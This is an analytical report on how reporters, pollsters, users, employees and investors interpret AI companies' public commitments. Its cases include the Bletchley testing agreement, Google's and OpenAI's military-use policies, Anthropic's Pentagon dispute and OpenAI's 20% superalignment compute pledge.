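The government shares the blame with reporters, since it used the strongest words and kept using them. A ministerial statement a week after the summit, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), lists among its results "a joint agreement for frontier AI models to be tested for safety". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told MPs in a UK Parliament hearing that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing". A journalist who checked the headline against ministers' accounts would have found they matched. The UK AI Safety Institute was more restrained in 2024, when it wrote that the companies had "agreed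 to collaborate on safety evaluations".

### From a loose agreement to a broken promise

In April 2024 Politico reported that Sunak was struggling to put the deal into practice. Only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release, while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet. Many people believed that all of them had promised this access, so the companies clearly seemed to have broken their word.

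The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called the story "a strong signal" that companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests, and argued for binding laws instead. Some readers objected that they could find no good source for the commitment. One suspected that the informal agreement was only the summit session on testing, whose published statement is "devoid of specific commitments".

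The reply argued that the companies had probably made some verbal agreement and violated its spirit, but conceded that it would be wrong to accuse the companies of violating "specific concrete commitments released in writing". The newsletter's first paragraph was then revised to describe the evidence more clearly.

The companies' reaction was one argument that a verbal agreement existed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson objected that an American company should only have to comply with American rules. As quoted, neither of them denied having agreed to anything, which is some evidence that the companies knew what the government expected of them. But a company still negotiating with British officials had good reason not to contradict their prime minister in public.

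The evidence also differs by company. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the three companies Sunak named in June 2023, so a critic could at least cite "early or priority access". Meta was not among them, so the case against it depends on what it accepted at the summit. A report that says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke the same promise omits this difference.

Members of Parliament took up the story the following month in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). The committee was cautious about the central claim. It was concerned by "suggestions" that the institute lacked access, added "if true", and wrote that a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley. It was less careful elsewhere. The summary refers to "the promised independent assessment", and the chapter on the summit repeats Clifford's description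 of the deal as one of the event's achievements. The chapter's footnote cites the chair's statement, which does not contain the promise.

Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* quoted the committee's phrase "reported agreement", but said in its own words that the firms had agreed to the access "on a voluntary basis" at the summit. Although "voluntary" is accurate, the sentence takes for granted that the companies had made the promise.

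The institute did get some of the access. By January 2025, TIME reported, it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By then, it was out of date to cite the Politico story as proof that OpenAI and Anthropic had shut out the British testers. But a reader of the 2023 headlines would have expected far more than three models to be tested before launch, and the institute often didn't publish its results or what the companies had done about them.

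Outsiders still can't easily check who is cooperating. The committee had asked the government to name the models the institute had tested before release, and any developers that had refused. In January 2026 an MP asked a similar question about the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it can access, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

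The subject returned to the news in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relied on a Financial Times report, described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing a model before release. Anthropic had given access to similar American organizations. Coverage now focused on national rivalry. ITPro reported officials' worries about a "protectionist" trend among American developers, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears that Washington alone would review the most advanced models.

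ITPro didn't mention the Bletchley agreement, though its report was about almost exactly the conduct the agreement addressed. In one way the report was more accurate than the coverage two years earlier, in 2024, because it treated access as something Anthropic had been granting and could stop granting. But it left out the one public text in which Anthropic had joined others in acknowledging that such tests should take place before deployment. Critics had treated that text as a firm promise in 2024.

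### Google's pledge on weapons

Headlines about Google's promise can be compared with the published text. In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage, Google published a set of AI principles in a post by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The post listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Pichai also wrote that Google would "continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas", including cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

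The Verge's headline said that Google had pledged not to develop AI weapons but "says it will still work with the military". The Washington Post's headline mentioned only the weapons pledge, saying that Google "bans development of artificial intelligence used in weaponry". That was also accurate, but someone who knew about the protests and saw only the Post's headline could easily have supposed that Google was leaving military work altogether.

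Google removed the list in February 2025. Wired reported that it had lifted "a ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance", and the Post reported that it had dropped a pledge not to use AI for either. These reports summarize the weapons commitment well, but they make the surveillance commitment sound much broader than it was. Google had ruled out only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", so the old commitment already allowed it to serve a government customer whose monitoring it considered consistent with those norms.

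In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The revision gave Google more freedom, but the company didn't announce any weapons work in the principles or state how it would use that freedom.

### The words OpenAI deleted

Reports on OpenAI's January 2024 policy change carried the opposite risk, that readers would think fewer restrictions remained than actually did. The Intercept broke the story under a headline about OpenAI quietly deleting its ban on using ChatGPT for "military and warfare". CNBC wrote that the company had removed a "ban on military use", and TechCrunch wrote that it had changed its policy "to allow military applications".

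All three headlines describe the deletion correctly, but none mentions that OpenAI still forbade customers to use its service to harm people and gave developing or using weapons as an example. The Intercept did explain this in the article. OpenAI's spokesperson also listed uses that were still banned, such as destroying property. The spokesperson defended the change by pointing to national security work that the company considered compatible with its mission, including a cybersecurity project with a Pentagon research agency.

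The policy still prohibited customers from building a missile guidance system with ChatGPT, though someone who read only the headline might have thought otherwise. The alarm did have some basis. The deleted words were broad enough to cover an army's paperwork as well as its weapons, and they were easy to apply because they depended only on who the customer was. Under a ban on harm, OpenAI would have to judge what a piece of software contributes to an attack.

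### Claude and the raid in Venezuela

Anthropic's terms were still in force when the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the US military had used Claude in the Venezuela raid that captured Nicolás Maduro the month before. The Guardian and Reuters repeated the story and added that the terms forbid using Claude for violence, weapons development or surveillance.

That summary of the public policy was fair and relevant. But readers who see it directly after the news of the raid may conclude that the military broke the rules or that Anthropic ignored a violation. The policy alone can't support either conclusion, because the government's contract may have set different terms. Whether any rules were broken also depends on what Claude did, and the first reports didn't establish whether it had summarized documents, helped choose targets or done something else.

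Accounts also conflict on whether Anthropic objected. An administration official told Axios that the company had asked whether its software played a part in the raid, and that the question had caused concern at the Pentagon. Anthropic denied discussing Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon. If the official was right, some people at Anthropic may have thought the raid came close to a limit. We can learn little from the episode about how the company read its own rules if Anthropic's account is correct. Reports that Anthropic stood by its policy over the raid therefore depend on the official's account.

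### Research on AI journalism

Researchers have studied where AI news comes from more than whether it reports companies' commitments accurately. The Reuters Institute at Oxford examined 760 articles from British news outlets in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, and about a third of the sources cited came from industry, roughly twice the share from universities.

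The count of industry sources predates ChatGPT and nearly all of the commitments discussed here. It suggests one way a company's own description of a promise could reach readers unchecked. But a reporter can quote a company and still describe its policy correctly, so the count doesn't measure how many articles are wrong. At Bletchley, the inflated wording came mainly from a government, which a count of industry sources would not include.

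No study seems to have measured how accurately news reports describe AI companies' commitments. Researchers could collect the coverage of a single pledge, record what each article claims about the six aspects of scope, and compare those claims with the pledge's text. They would need to score headlines separately from articles. It would be harder to agree beforehand on what the companies had accepted in a document as loose as the Bletchley statement.

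## What surveys show about users and the public

Pollsters have asked Americans whether they trust AI companies, whether they want stricter rules, and whose side they took in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. No poll seems to have asked them what an AI company's usage policy or safety framework says. A poll could easily ask, for example, whether Anthropic's rules allow the US military to use Claude. Without questions like that, polls can show how many people have heard of a promise and how they feel about the company that made it, but not how they interpret it.

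### Awareness of the Anthropic dispute

The best figure on awareness comes from *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF. Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults for ITIF on 25 February 2026 and found that 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, while 12% had heard "a lot". Amodei published his refusal the next day, so awareness probably rose soon afterwards.

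In the same poll, 67% agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government wants something different. People can hold that view without knowing that any company has set limits. At least 23% of the sample agreed despite having heard little or nothing about the dispute, because the 67% who agreed and the 56% who had heard little or nothing add up to 123%.

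Polls in March found similar sympathies. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026) reports that 44% thought AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools, while 25% thought the military should be able to use them any way it wants. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), 47% of registered voters sided with Anthropic and 31% with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

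Change Research told respondents that Anthropic's rules limit military uses to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth believed AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions, before asking them to choose a side. Even someone who had never heard of Anthropic could therefore answer. This is a reasonable way to measure sympathy, but respondents were reacting to the pollster's summary of the rules, which did not mention exceptions for government customers.

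A few voters also left comments, which are rare evidence of how the public understood the terms. One man objected that Anthropic had accepted $200 million of public money, so "they can't say afterwards how this technology is to be used". He seems to have underread the rules by assuming that Anthropic added its limits after it took the contract, when its published restrictions on weapons work were older. One comment can't show how many people made the same mistake.

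### Trust and the demand for rules

When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, 14% chose AI companies and 14% chose the military. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with only 22%, and 25% weren't sure. Because respondents named only the institution they trusted most, the other 86% didn't necessarily distrust AI companies.

AI companies do worse in surveys that ask more directly about trust. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults that February, and The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it. By September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none.

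Many people also doubt the companies' motives. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43% thought the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public and 33% felt they didn't know enough to judge. These were proposals for laws, though, and people may judge a company's promises about its own conduct differently.

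The most relevant poll on voluntary commitments is AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It asked likely voters to choose between two approaches and presented most of the options with the strongest objection to them. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Support for required review was lower among voters under 35, at 50%.

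These answers show which arrangement people want, but not whether they know which one exists now. For example, a voter who wants the government to test every powerful model before release may think it already does because of a headline about Bletchley Park.

Some people may also want something between a company's promise and a law. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, offered 2,000 adults six ways to manage the most powerful AI systems, including the US government, a private company and no oversight. The respondents preferred multinational and public-private partnerships. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the most trusted regulators were independent experts outside government and industry.

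Whatever Americans believe AI companies have promised, most still want more government regulation. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports that 76% of Americans in October thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Among daily AI users, who have had the most chances to see the companies' terms, 73% thought so.

Several of the polls' sponsors have a stake in the results. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) announced a poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president had just joined other former officials in asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Sponsors can also choose which finding to put in the headline. ITIF's title is about companies setting limits, which 53% supported when the poll spelled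 out the trade-off, but 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Still, the universities' polls on regulation lean the same way as the advocacy groups' polls, so the general direction of opinion probably doesn't depend on who paid.

| Poll | Fieldwork in 2026 | Sample | Who ran or commissioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | A research organization |
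| ITIF | 25 February | 1,976 adults | A technology think tank |
| Rocco | 6–8 March | 2,200 adults | An advocacy group that had taken a position on the dispute |
| Change Research | 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | A polling firm |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | A group that does research and polling on AI policy |
| Verasight | 18–19 June | 1,690 adults | A survey company |
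| Millman | October | 2,980 adults | A university centre, for its podcast |

### What people think a privacy policy is

Online privacy research has tested what people think a company's document promises. A privacy policy is a legal notice that explains what a company does with people's data, which could include selling all of it. Pew Research Center's *Half of online Americans don't know what a privacy policy is* reports on a 2014 survey that asked internet users whether it is true that a company that posts a privacy policy ensures that it keeps all the information it collects confidential. In the survey, 52% wrongly answered "true" and 44% correctly answered "false".

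Pew based the question on the work of Joseph Turow, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, who had been asking versions of it since 2003. *Persistent Misperceptions*, by Turow, Hennessy and Draper, brings together five of the university's surveys and Pew's. The share of wrong answers ranged from 54% in Pew's survey to 73% in 2009. Three of the surveys asked, in nearly identical words, whether a site with a privacy policy needs a visitor's permission to share information with other companies. The share who wrongly thought so fell from 73% in 2009 to 65% in 2012 and 63% in 2015.

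Turow and colleagues left out people who were unsure or didn't answer. Including them changes the three figures to roughly 62%, 53% and 58% of everyone surveyed. A majority still held the mistaken belief each time, but the share no longer declines steadily.

People can also guess on true-or-false questions. If everyone had guessed, about half would have been wrong, so Pew's 52% is weak evidence of a shared misconception by itself. Guessing is a much less plausible explanation for the results above 70% in 2005 and 2009. However, some people may have agreed with whatever statement they heard, and agreeing was the wrong answer in all of these surveys.

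Turow's explanation is that many people never open the document and "simply look at the label", taking "privacy policy" to mean a policy of protecting privacy. But a privacy policy need not protect privacy, just as a shop's refund policy can be never to give refunds. Turow and colleagues recall that in 1998 the FTC suggested the title "information practice statement", which didn't catch on, possibly because companies liked the ambiguity of "privacy policy". They propose that only companies that don't share data without permission should be allowed to use the term.

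People may also read their own expectations into privacy notices. In a 2015 study, the business ethicist Kirsten Martin found that people thought privacy notices gave them more protection than the notices did.

People who misunderstood the label were more likely to be satisfied with privacy protections. In both 2009 and 2012, 62% of them agreed that existing laws and organizational practices protected consumers' privacy reasonably well. Among those who understood the label, 44% agreed in 2009 and 40% in 2012. If the misreading caused the satisfaction, a reassuring label could reduce the pressure for stronger rules. But trusting people may also tend to give the reassuring answer to both questions. An experiment could separate these explanations, but a survey can't.

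### What users know about ChatGPT's privacy policy

The study that comes closest to testing how people read an AI company's own text also concerns privacy. For *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) gave 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work eleven statements drawn from OpenAI's privacy policies. Participants marked each statement as true, wrong or unsure, and on average they got 36% right. 90% mistakenly believed the policy guaranteed that OpenAI would anonymize their personal information, which the policy mentions only as a possibility. 84% wrongly thought OpenAI claimed to ensure the security of online communication channels.

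Reading "may" as "will" is clearly overreading, but the study probably overstates how common it was. Nirschl and colleagues counted "unsure" as an incorrect answer, so the 90% may include people who had no belief about anonymization. The answers also seem to date from early 2024, since ChatGPT's enterprise plan had been available for only five months at the time.

The researchers also did not record which version of ChatGPT people used. OpenAI excludes business customers' data from training by default, so the right answer depends on the customer, as it does with usage policies. A bank employee with an enterprise account could have been marked wrong for saying that ChatGPT doesn't train on what she types, even though this was true of her own account.

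Most participants had a university education and a third worked in IT and technology, so they were more likely than most people to know the answers. Those whose employers had rules on generative AI scored 39%, compared with 34% for the rest, so workplace rules didn't help much.

More experience with AI may not help either. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a test of 12 statements about AI in general, given to 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of all respondents, but their average score on the test was 49%, compared with 48% overall.

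Many people don't know about the companies' default practices. DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* surveyed 1,944 American adults in June 2026. It found that 53% didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25% knew that courts and law enforcement can subpoena chats. DuckDuckGo offers its own private AI chat service, so it benefits when people worry about the alternatives. The figures also show a lack of knowledge more than a misreading, because someone who has never thought about training hasn't read any document as forbidding it.

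These results fit Newman and Sawicki's view in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026) that users seldom read or understand such terms, even though these can radically alter their rights.

Users can also make the opposite mistake and trust a commitment too little. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), some participants doubted that a switch for opting out of model training would stop a chatbot from learning from their conversations. Seeing the switch made some of them fear that the company was using their data. If the switch works as labelled, these users doubted a real promise, and the company lost trust by offering the switch.

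### How far the comparison goes

The privacy research applies only partly to the other documents that AI companies publish. The label "usage policy" isn't especially comforting, because it sounds like a set of rules for users, which is mostly what a usage policy is. The names of safety frameworks are more like "privacy policy". Someone who sees only the title *Responsible Scaling Policy* could assume that the company has promised to develop AI responsibly, whatever the document says. That would be another example of Turow's label effect, but nobody seems to have tested it.

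People see links to privacy policies whenever they sign up for a service, but most who know anything about a weapons ban or a safety framework probably learned it from the news. A headline, unlike a link, describes some of the content, so readers are more likely to get the details wrong than to misunderstand what kind of document it is.

Misunderstandings of Anthropic's weapons policy are harder to measure than misunderstandings of privacy policies. People who think that a privacy policy guarantees confidentiality are wrong, but the belief that Anthropic bans weapons development is right for some customers and possibly wrong for others. A true-or-false question therefore wouldn't work, and a survey would have to ask about specific cases, such as a private arms manufacturer, a US intelligence agency and a drone that waits for a human to approve a strike.

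Users also have a more direct interest in privacy than in weapons rules. A doctor who pastes a patient's records into ChatGPT, believing OpenAI will anonymize them, may harm the patient and break the law. Someone who uses Claude to write emails can misunderstand the weapons ban for years without noticing. People would probably make even less effort to check the weapons rules, though the surveys don't test this.

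### The move from ChatGPT to Claude

At the end of February 2026, many users acted on what they believed about two companies' promises. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on Friday 27 February. According to Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026), the number of Americans who removed the ChatGPT app rose by 295% the next day, compared with an average daily change of 9% over the previous month.

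Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the top app in Apple's App Store that weekend. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reported that Claude's free active users had increased by more than 60% since the start of the year and that daily sign-ups had quadrupled. QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott OpenAI, counted around 2.5 million pledges to unsubscribe, according to Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*.

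These numbers look smaller beside the two companies' user bases. The *Epoch AI / Ipsos National AI Usage Survey* (2026) asked 2,021 American adults between 3 and 6 March which AI services they had used in the past week. Of those surveyed, 31% had used ChatGPT and 3% had used Claude. That 31% represents roughly 80 million people, so even if every pledge to QuitGPT had come from an American user who followed through, ChatGPT would have lost about 3% of those users. App store rankings reflect recent downloads, which can surge while the total number of users stays small.

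ChatGPT's share of users was also falling before the deal. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that ChatGPT's share of daily users among the top seven chatbot apps in the US fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026. Google's Gemini gained the most. Claude's rise in the App Store had begun with its Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Claude ranked 42nd before they appeared and stayed in the top ten afterwards. The Pentagon dispute probably explains Claude's sudden jump that weekend, but not its whole rise since January.

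Anthropic had a Pentagon contract, which it lost over its two red lines, and Amodei said afterwards that he was still open to military work within them. It is therefore inaccurate to say that users were rewarding the company for refusing to work with the military.

Some accounts from that week could easily have misled people about this. Sensor Tower attributed Claude's growth to Anthropic's "decision to decline a partnership with the Pentagon", as if there had been no partnership before. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) correctly reported that Anthropic had lost a contract, but it described the red lines as covering "mass surveillance" and left out the word "domestic". QuitGPT's website said that ChatGPT had taken "Trump's killer robot deal", but the published terms did not commit OpenAI to building autonomous weapons, though they left some room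 for them.

Downloads can't show which of these accounts people believed. Three people who install Claude on the same Saturday each count as one download, even if their reasons differ. Ana, for example, might have read too much into Anthropic's position and think the company does no military work. Ben might understand the position, know that Claude is already on military networks, and want to reward the company for keeping two limits. Carla might be tired of the ads in ChatGPT and not have thought about Anthropic's position at all.

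Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* offers a little evidence, since it includes interviews with people at a protest in San Francisco. One of them, Milliken, hadn't followed the dispute closely but had switched to Gemini. "It was scary how quickly they were fine with whatever the government wanted," she said of OpenAI. Google had dropped its own pledge on weapons and surveillance a year earlier, so Gemini was an odd choice for anyone comparing the companies' written promises. Milliken seems to have been judging how OpenAI had behaved that week, which is sensible but doesn't require reading any policy. Several other protesters were already loyal to Claude and had no need to switch.

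QuitGPT's supporters had other motives too. The campaign's website listed a $25 million donation to MAGA Inc. by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Some supporters worried about users' privacy. Any who moved to Claude for that reason still had to change a setting, because Stanford University (2025) had reported that Anthropic would train its models on customers' conversations unless they opted out. Stanford also reported that six leading American companies fed users' inputs back into their models.

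The episode therefore provides little evidence of how well users understood the commitments, but it does show that a public quarrel over a promise can drive away a company's customers within a day. OpenAI added its stricter clause on surveillance on 2 March, although the timing alone doesn't show that it did so because it had lost users.

### How people can distrust companies and still overread them

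Even if three quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, many could still read too much into the companies' promises. Someone can believe that a company promised to let the government test every model and also expect it to break that promise. That person may be overstating what the company promised, even if the expectation turns out to be right. When the company then releases a model without a government test, this person will accuse it of breaking its promise, while someone who had read the text would make a different complaint.

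The research on ChatGPT fits this explanation. Participants in the study by Nirschl and colleagues were fairly worried about privacy, with an average score of 3.88 out of 5, but their worry was almost unrelated to how much they knew about OpenAI's policy (the correlation was 0.01). Worried people were no better at recognizing that there was no guarantee of anonymization. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), participants likewise tended to disagree that their conversations with chatbots would remain private, but people can have this general doubt without knowing what a particular clause says.

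People also rely on companies they don't trust. In DuckDuckGo's survey, only 14% of respondents mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data. Yet 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from someone they trusted, such as a close friend, parent or doctor. Some may have believed the chats were private, and others may have decided the help was worth the risk.

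Distrust of the industry can even make one company's promise more attractive. The polls mostly ask about "AI companies" as a group, and people may make exceptions for particular companies. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reports interviews with people who used chatbots for mental health support. Several had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because Anthropic stated at the time that it would not link data from separate sessions. One, who followed companies' privacy policies closely, used Claude almost exclusively for such conversations because of ChatGPT's reputation and the "better data privacy protections that Anthropic provides".

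That person may have read Anthropic's policy correctly, but relying on it meant keeping up with each new version, and few users do that. Most of these polls would count someone who distrusts OpenAI as a sceptic, even if they moved to Claude because of a single statement and never looked at the terms again, and that statement has since gone out of date.

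## What employees, investors and close followers took to be promised

Most users never read the documents that set out AI companies' commitments. People who work for the companies, invest in them or write about them often do, and a few can ask the chief executive what a sentence means, but they still end up with different versions of the same promise. In July 2023 OpenAI made a pledge about computing power, and an interviewer, five senators and eventually OpenAI's own chief executive each changed it when they restated it.

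### OpenAI's 20% of compute

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a research team led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than humans, a problem OpenAI called superintelligence alignment. The research needed compute, in practice time on specialized chips, and OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to it over the four years.

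The words "to date" mean the 20% is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In an interview for a podcast by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Leike told Wiblin that this included everything OpenAI then had access to or had ordered. Chips it ordered later wouldn't count. But OpenAI didn't specify how quickly it would hand over the 20%, which matters a lot at a fast-growing company.

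Suppose a company makes a similar pledge when its chips, including those on order, can do 100 units of work a year. Its total then doubles annually, to 200, 400 and 800 units. Its researchers could receive any of these amounts, depending on how the company reads its own promise:

| What "20%" might mean | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
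| 20% of the compute at signing, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the compute at signing, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |

The most generous reading yields fifteen times as much as the least generous. The top two rows are identical in the first year, so researchers who expected 300 units and managers who planned for 80 wouldn't discover their disagreement until the second year. Under the reading in the last row, the researchers would have four units after three years, and the company could still truthfully say it was keeping its word.

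OpenAI's wording rules out the top row but fits any of the other three. The team apparently didn't know which one OpenAI meant. Kahn's (2024) Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or a percent or two at first with most of it at the end.

Outsiders who followed the company closely also disagreed about what the 20% covered. One commentator pointed out at the time that 20% of the compute secured so far was different from 20% of future compute. A reader replied that he was "pretty sure" it meant 20% of everything OpenAI would have over the four years. Wiblin introduced the interview by saying that OpenAI would be "giving over 20% of their computational resources" to the project. He left out the limit to compute already secured, and a listener could even have heard "over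 20%" as "more than 20%".

Wiblin did later restore the pledge's limit to current compute, when he asked Leike a sceptical listener's question. The listener wondered whether 20% of the current amount might end up looking small, since OpenAI's compute was growing every year. Leike answered that it was fairer to compare the pledge with what OpenAI had previously spent on alignment, and that it was "a lot more" than a threefold increase.

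It was also unclear who would get the compute. Near the top of its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was starting a new team and dedicating the compute "to this effort", which sounds like the team's effort. Further down, it assigned the compute to the problem, called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected "many teams to contribute". Leike told Wiblin that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team", because another group might use much of it to scale up the team's methods. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he said, seeming to correct himself mid-sentence, that it would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

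### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, after both leaders had left. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its compute had never come close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. The six people said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests.

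The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or equity if they spoke openly. They disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned, while one said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. But they all agreed the allocation was small, and when Leike resigned, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Their account of the amount therefore seems fairly reliable, and more reliable than any one explanation of the cause. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

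It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the pledge. The sources knew what one team received, and other teams might have spent compute on the same problem. The four years also don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still provide most of the compute in the last year. Nothing in the public record suggests that it had planned to do so, though, and repeatedly refusing chips to its "chief basic research bet" fits poorly with such a plan. The evidence better supports the charge that OpenAI neglected the purpose of its promise than the charge that it had already broken it.

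In July 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman about the report and asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". Their wording was broader than the original commitment. Dropping "secured to date" made the promise much larger, and replacing superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general made it much easier to keep.

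OpenAI accepted the second change. It replied that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety over several years, and that it had always intended this to cover safety work across the company. NDTV reported that Altman then repeated this on social media, but he wrote "at least 20% of the computing resources" without mentioning when OpenAI had secured them, so readers could think the commitment also covered computing resources OpenAI acquired later.

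The 2023 announcement supports OpenAI on one point, since it never reserved the compute for a single team. But it doesn't support a wider purpose than aligning superintelligence, which is what OpenAI promised the compute for. OpenAI described its work on making ChatGPT safer and preventing misuse as separate and already under way. If that work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge by doing what it would have done anyway.

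One critic, who had called the reply gaslighting, later conceded that OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, not to the team. He still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the commitment, but he dropped the part of the accusation that the announcement contradicted. The senators could have pressed OpenAI harder by asking what share of the compute it had secured by July 2023 had so far gone to superintelligence alignment.

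### The belief that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier

In March 2024 Anthropic released its Claude 3 models and announced that they set "new industry benchmarks". Several people believed Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier, meaning the best capabilities that any AI company had achieved, and accused it of breaking that promise. The 20% pledge was in writing, but nobody could find this promise in any document.

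The best-known of them, Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz, had the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had a policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then described a conversation with Amodei from late October 2022. As Gwern remembered it, Anthropic would invest heavily in building models at or beyond the frontier for its own safety research, but would release only second-best models and wait for a competitor to move first.

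The two accounts support each other less than they seem to. Under the policy Gwern described, Anthropic could have kept the world's most capable model unreleased for a year without breaking its word. Under Moskovitz's version, that might have been a violation, depending on what "meaningfully" meant and whether such a model counted. Neither account specifies how long the policy would last, or whether Amodei was making a promise or explaining his current strategy.

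The closest written evidence is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which said that the company generally didn't publish its capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic had finished training the first Claude in spring 2022, chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, and begun to deploy it once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. In an early podcast interview, Amodei had also said that the company shouldn't be racing ahead and should work on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

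Anthropic didn't promise in these passages to stay behind its competitors, though anyone who read them in 2023 could reasonably have expected it to be cautious about releasing a record-breaking model. In the same essay, the company argued that safety research required frontier models and called the choice between speeding up the field and falling behind it a "difficult trade-off". It also said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" soon, which implies that the essay wasn't one. When Anthropic published those commitments that September, it tied its progress to its own safeguards, not to what its competitors had released.

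According to a leaked pitch deck, Anthropic told investors it believed the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Critics thought this contradicted what Moskovitz had heard. Gwern disagreed, arguing that a company can be far ahead with models it hasn't released.

Some of Anthropic's defenders replied that members of the AI safety community had heard what they hoped to hear. They noted that the critics spoke of an "implication" or an "impression", which is weaker than a commitment. An Anthropic employee recalled that, before joining, he had never concluded that the company wouldn't advance the state of the art, and had understood its strategy as thinking carefully about each release. Other employees reportedly agreed that holding back had been a real priority for a while, but not an explicit policy.

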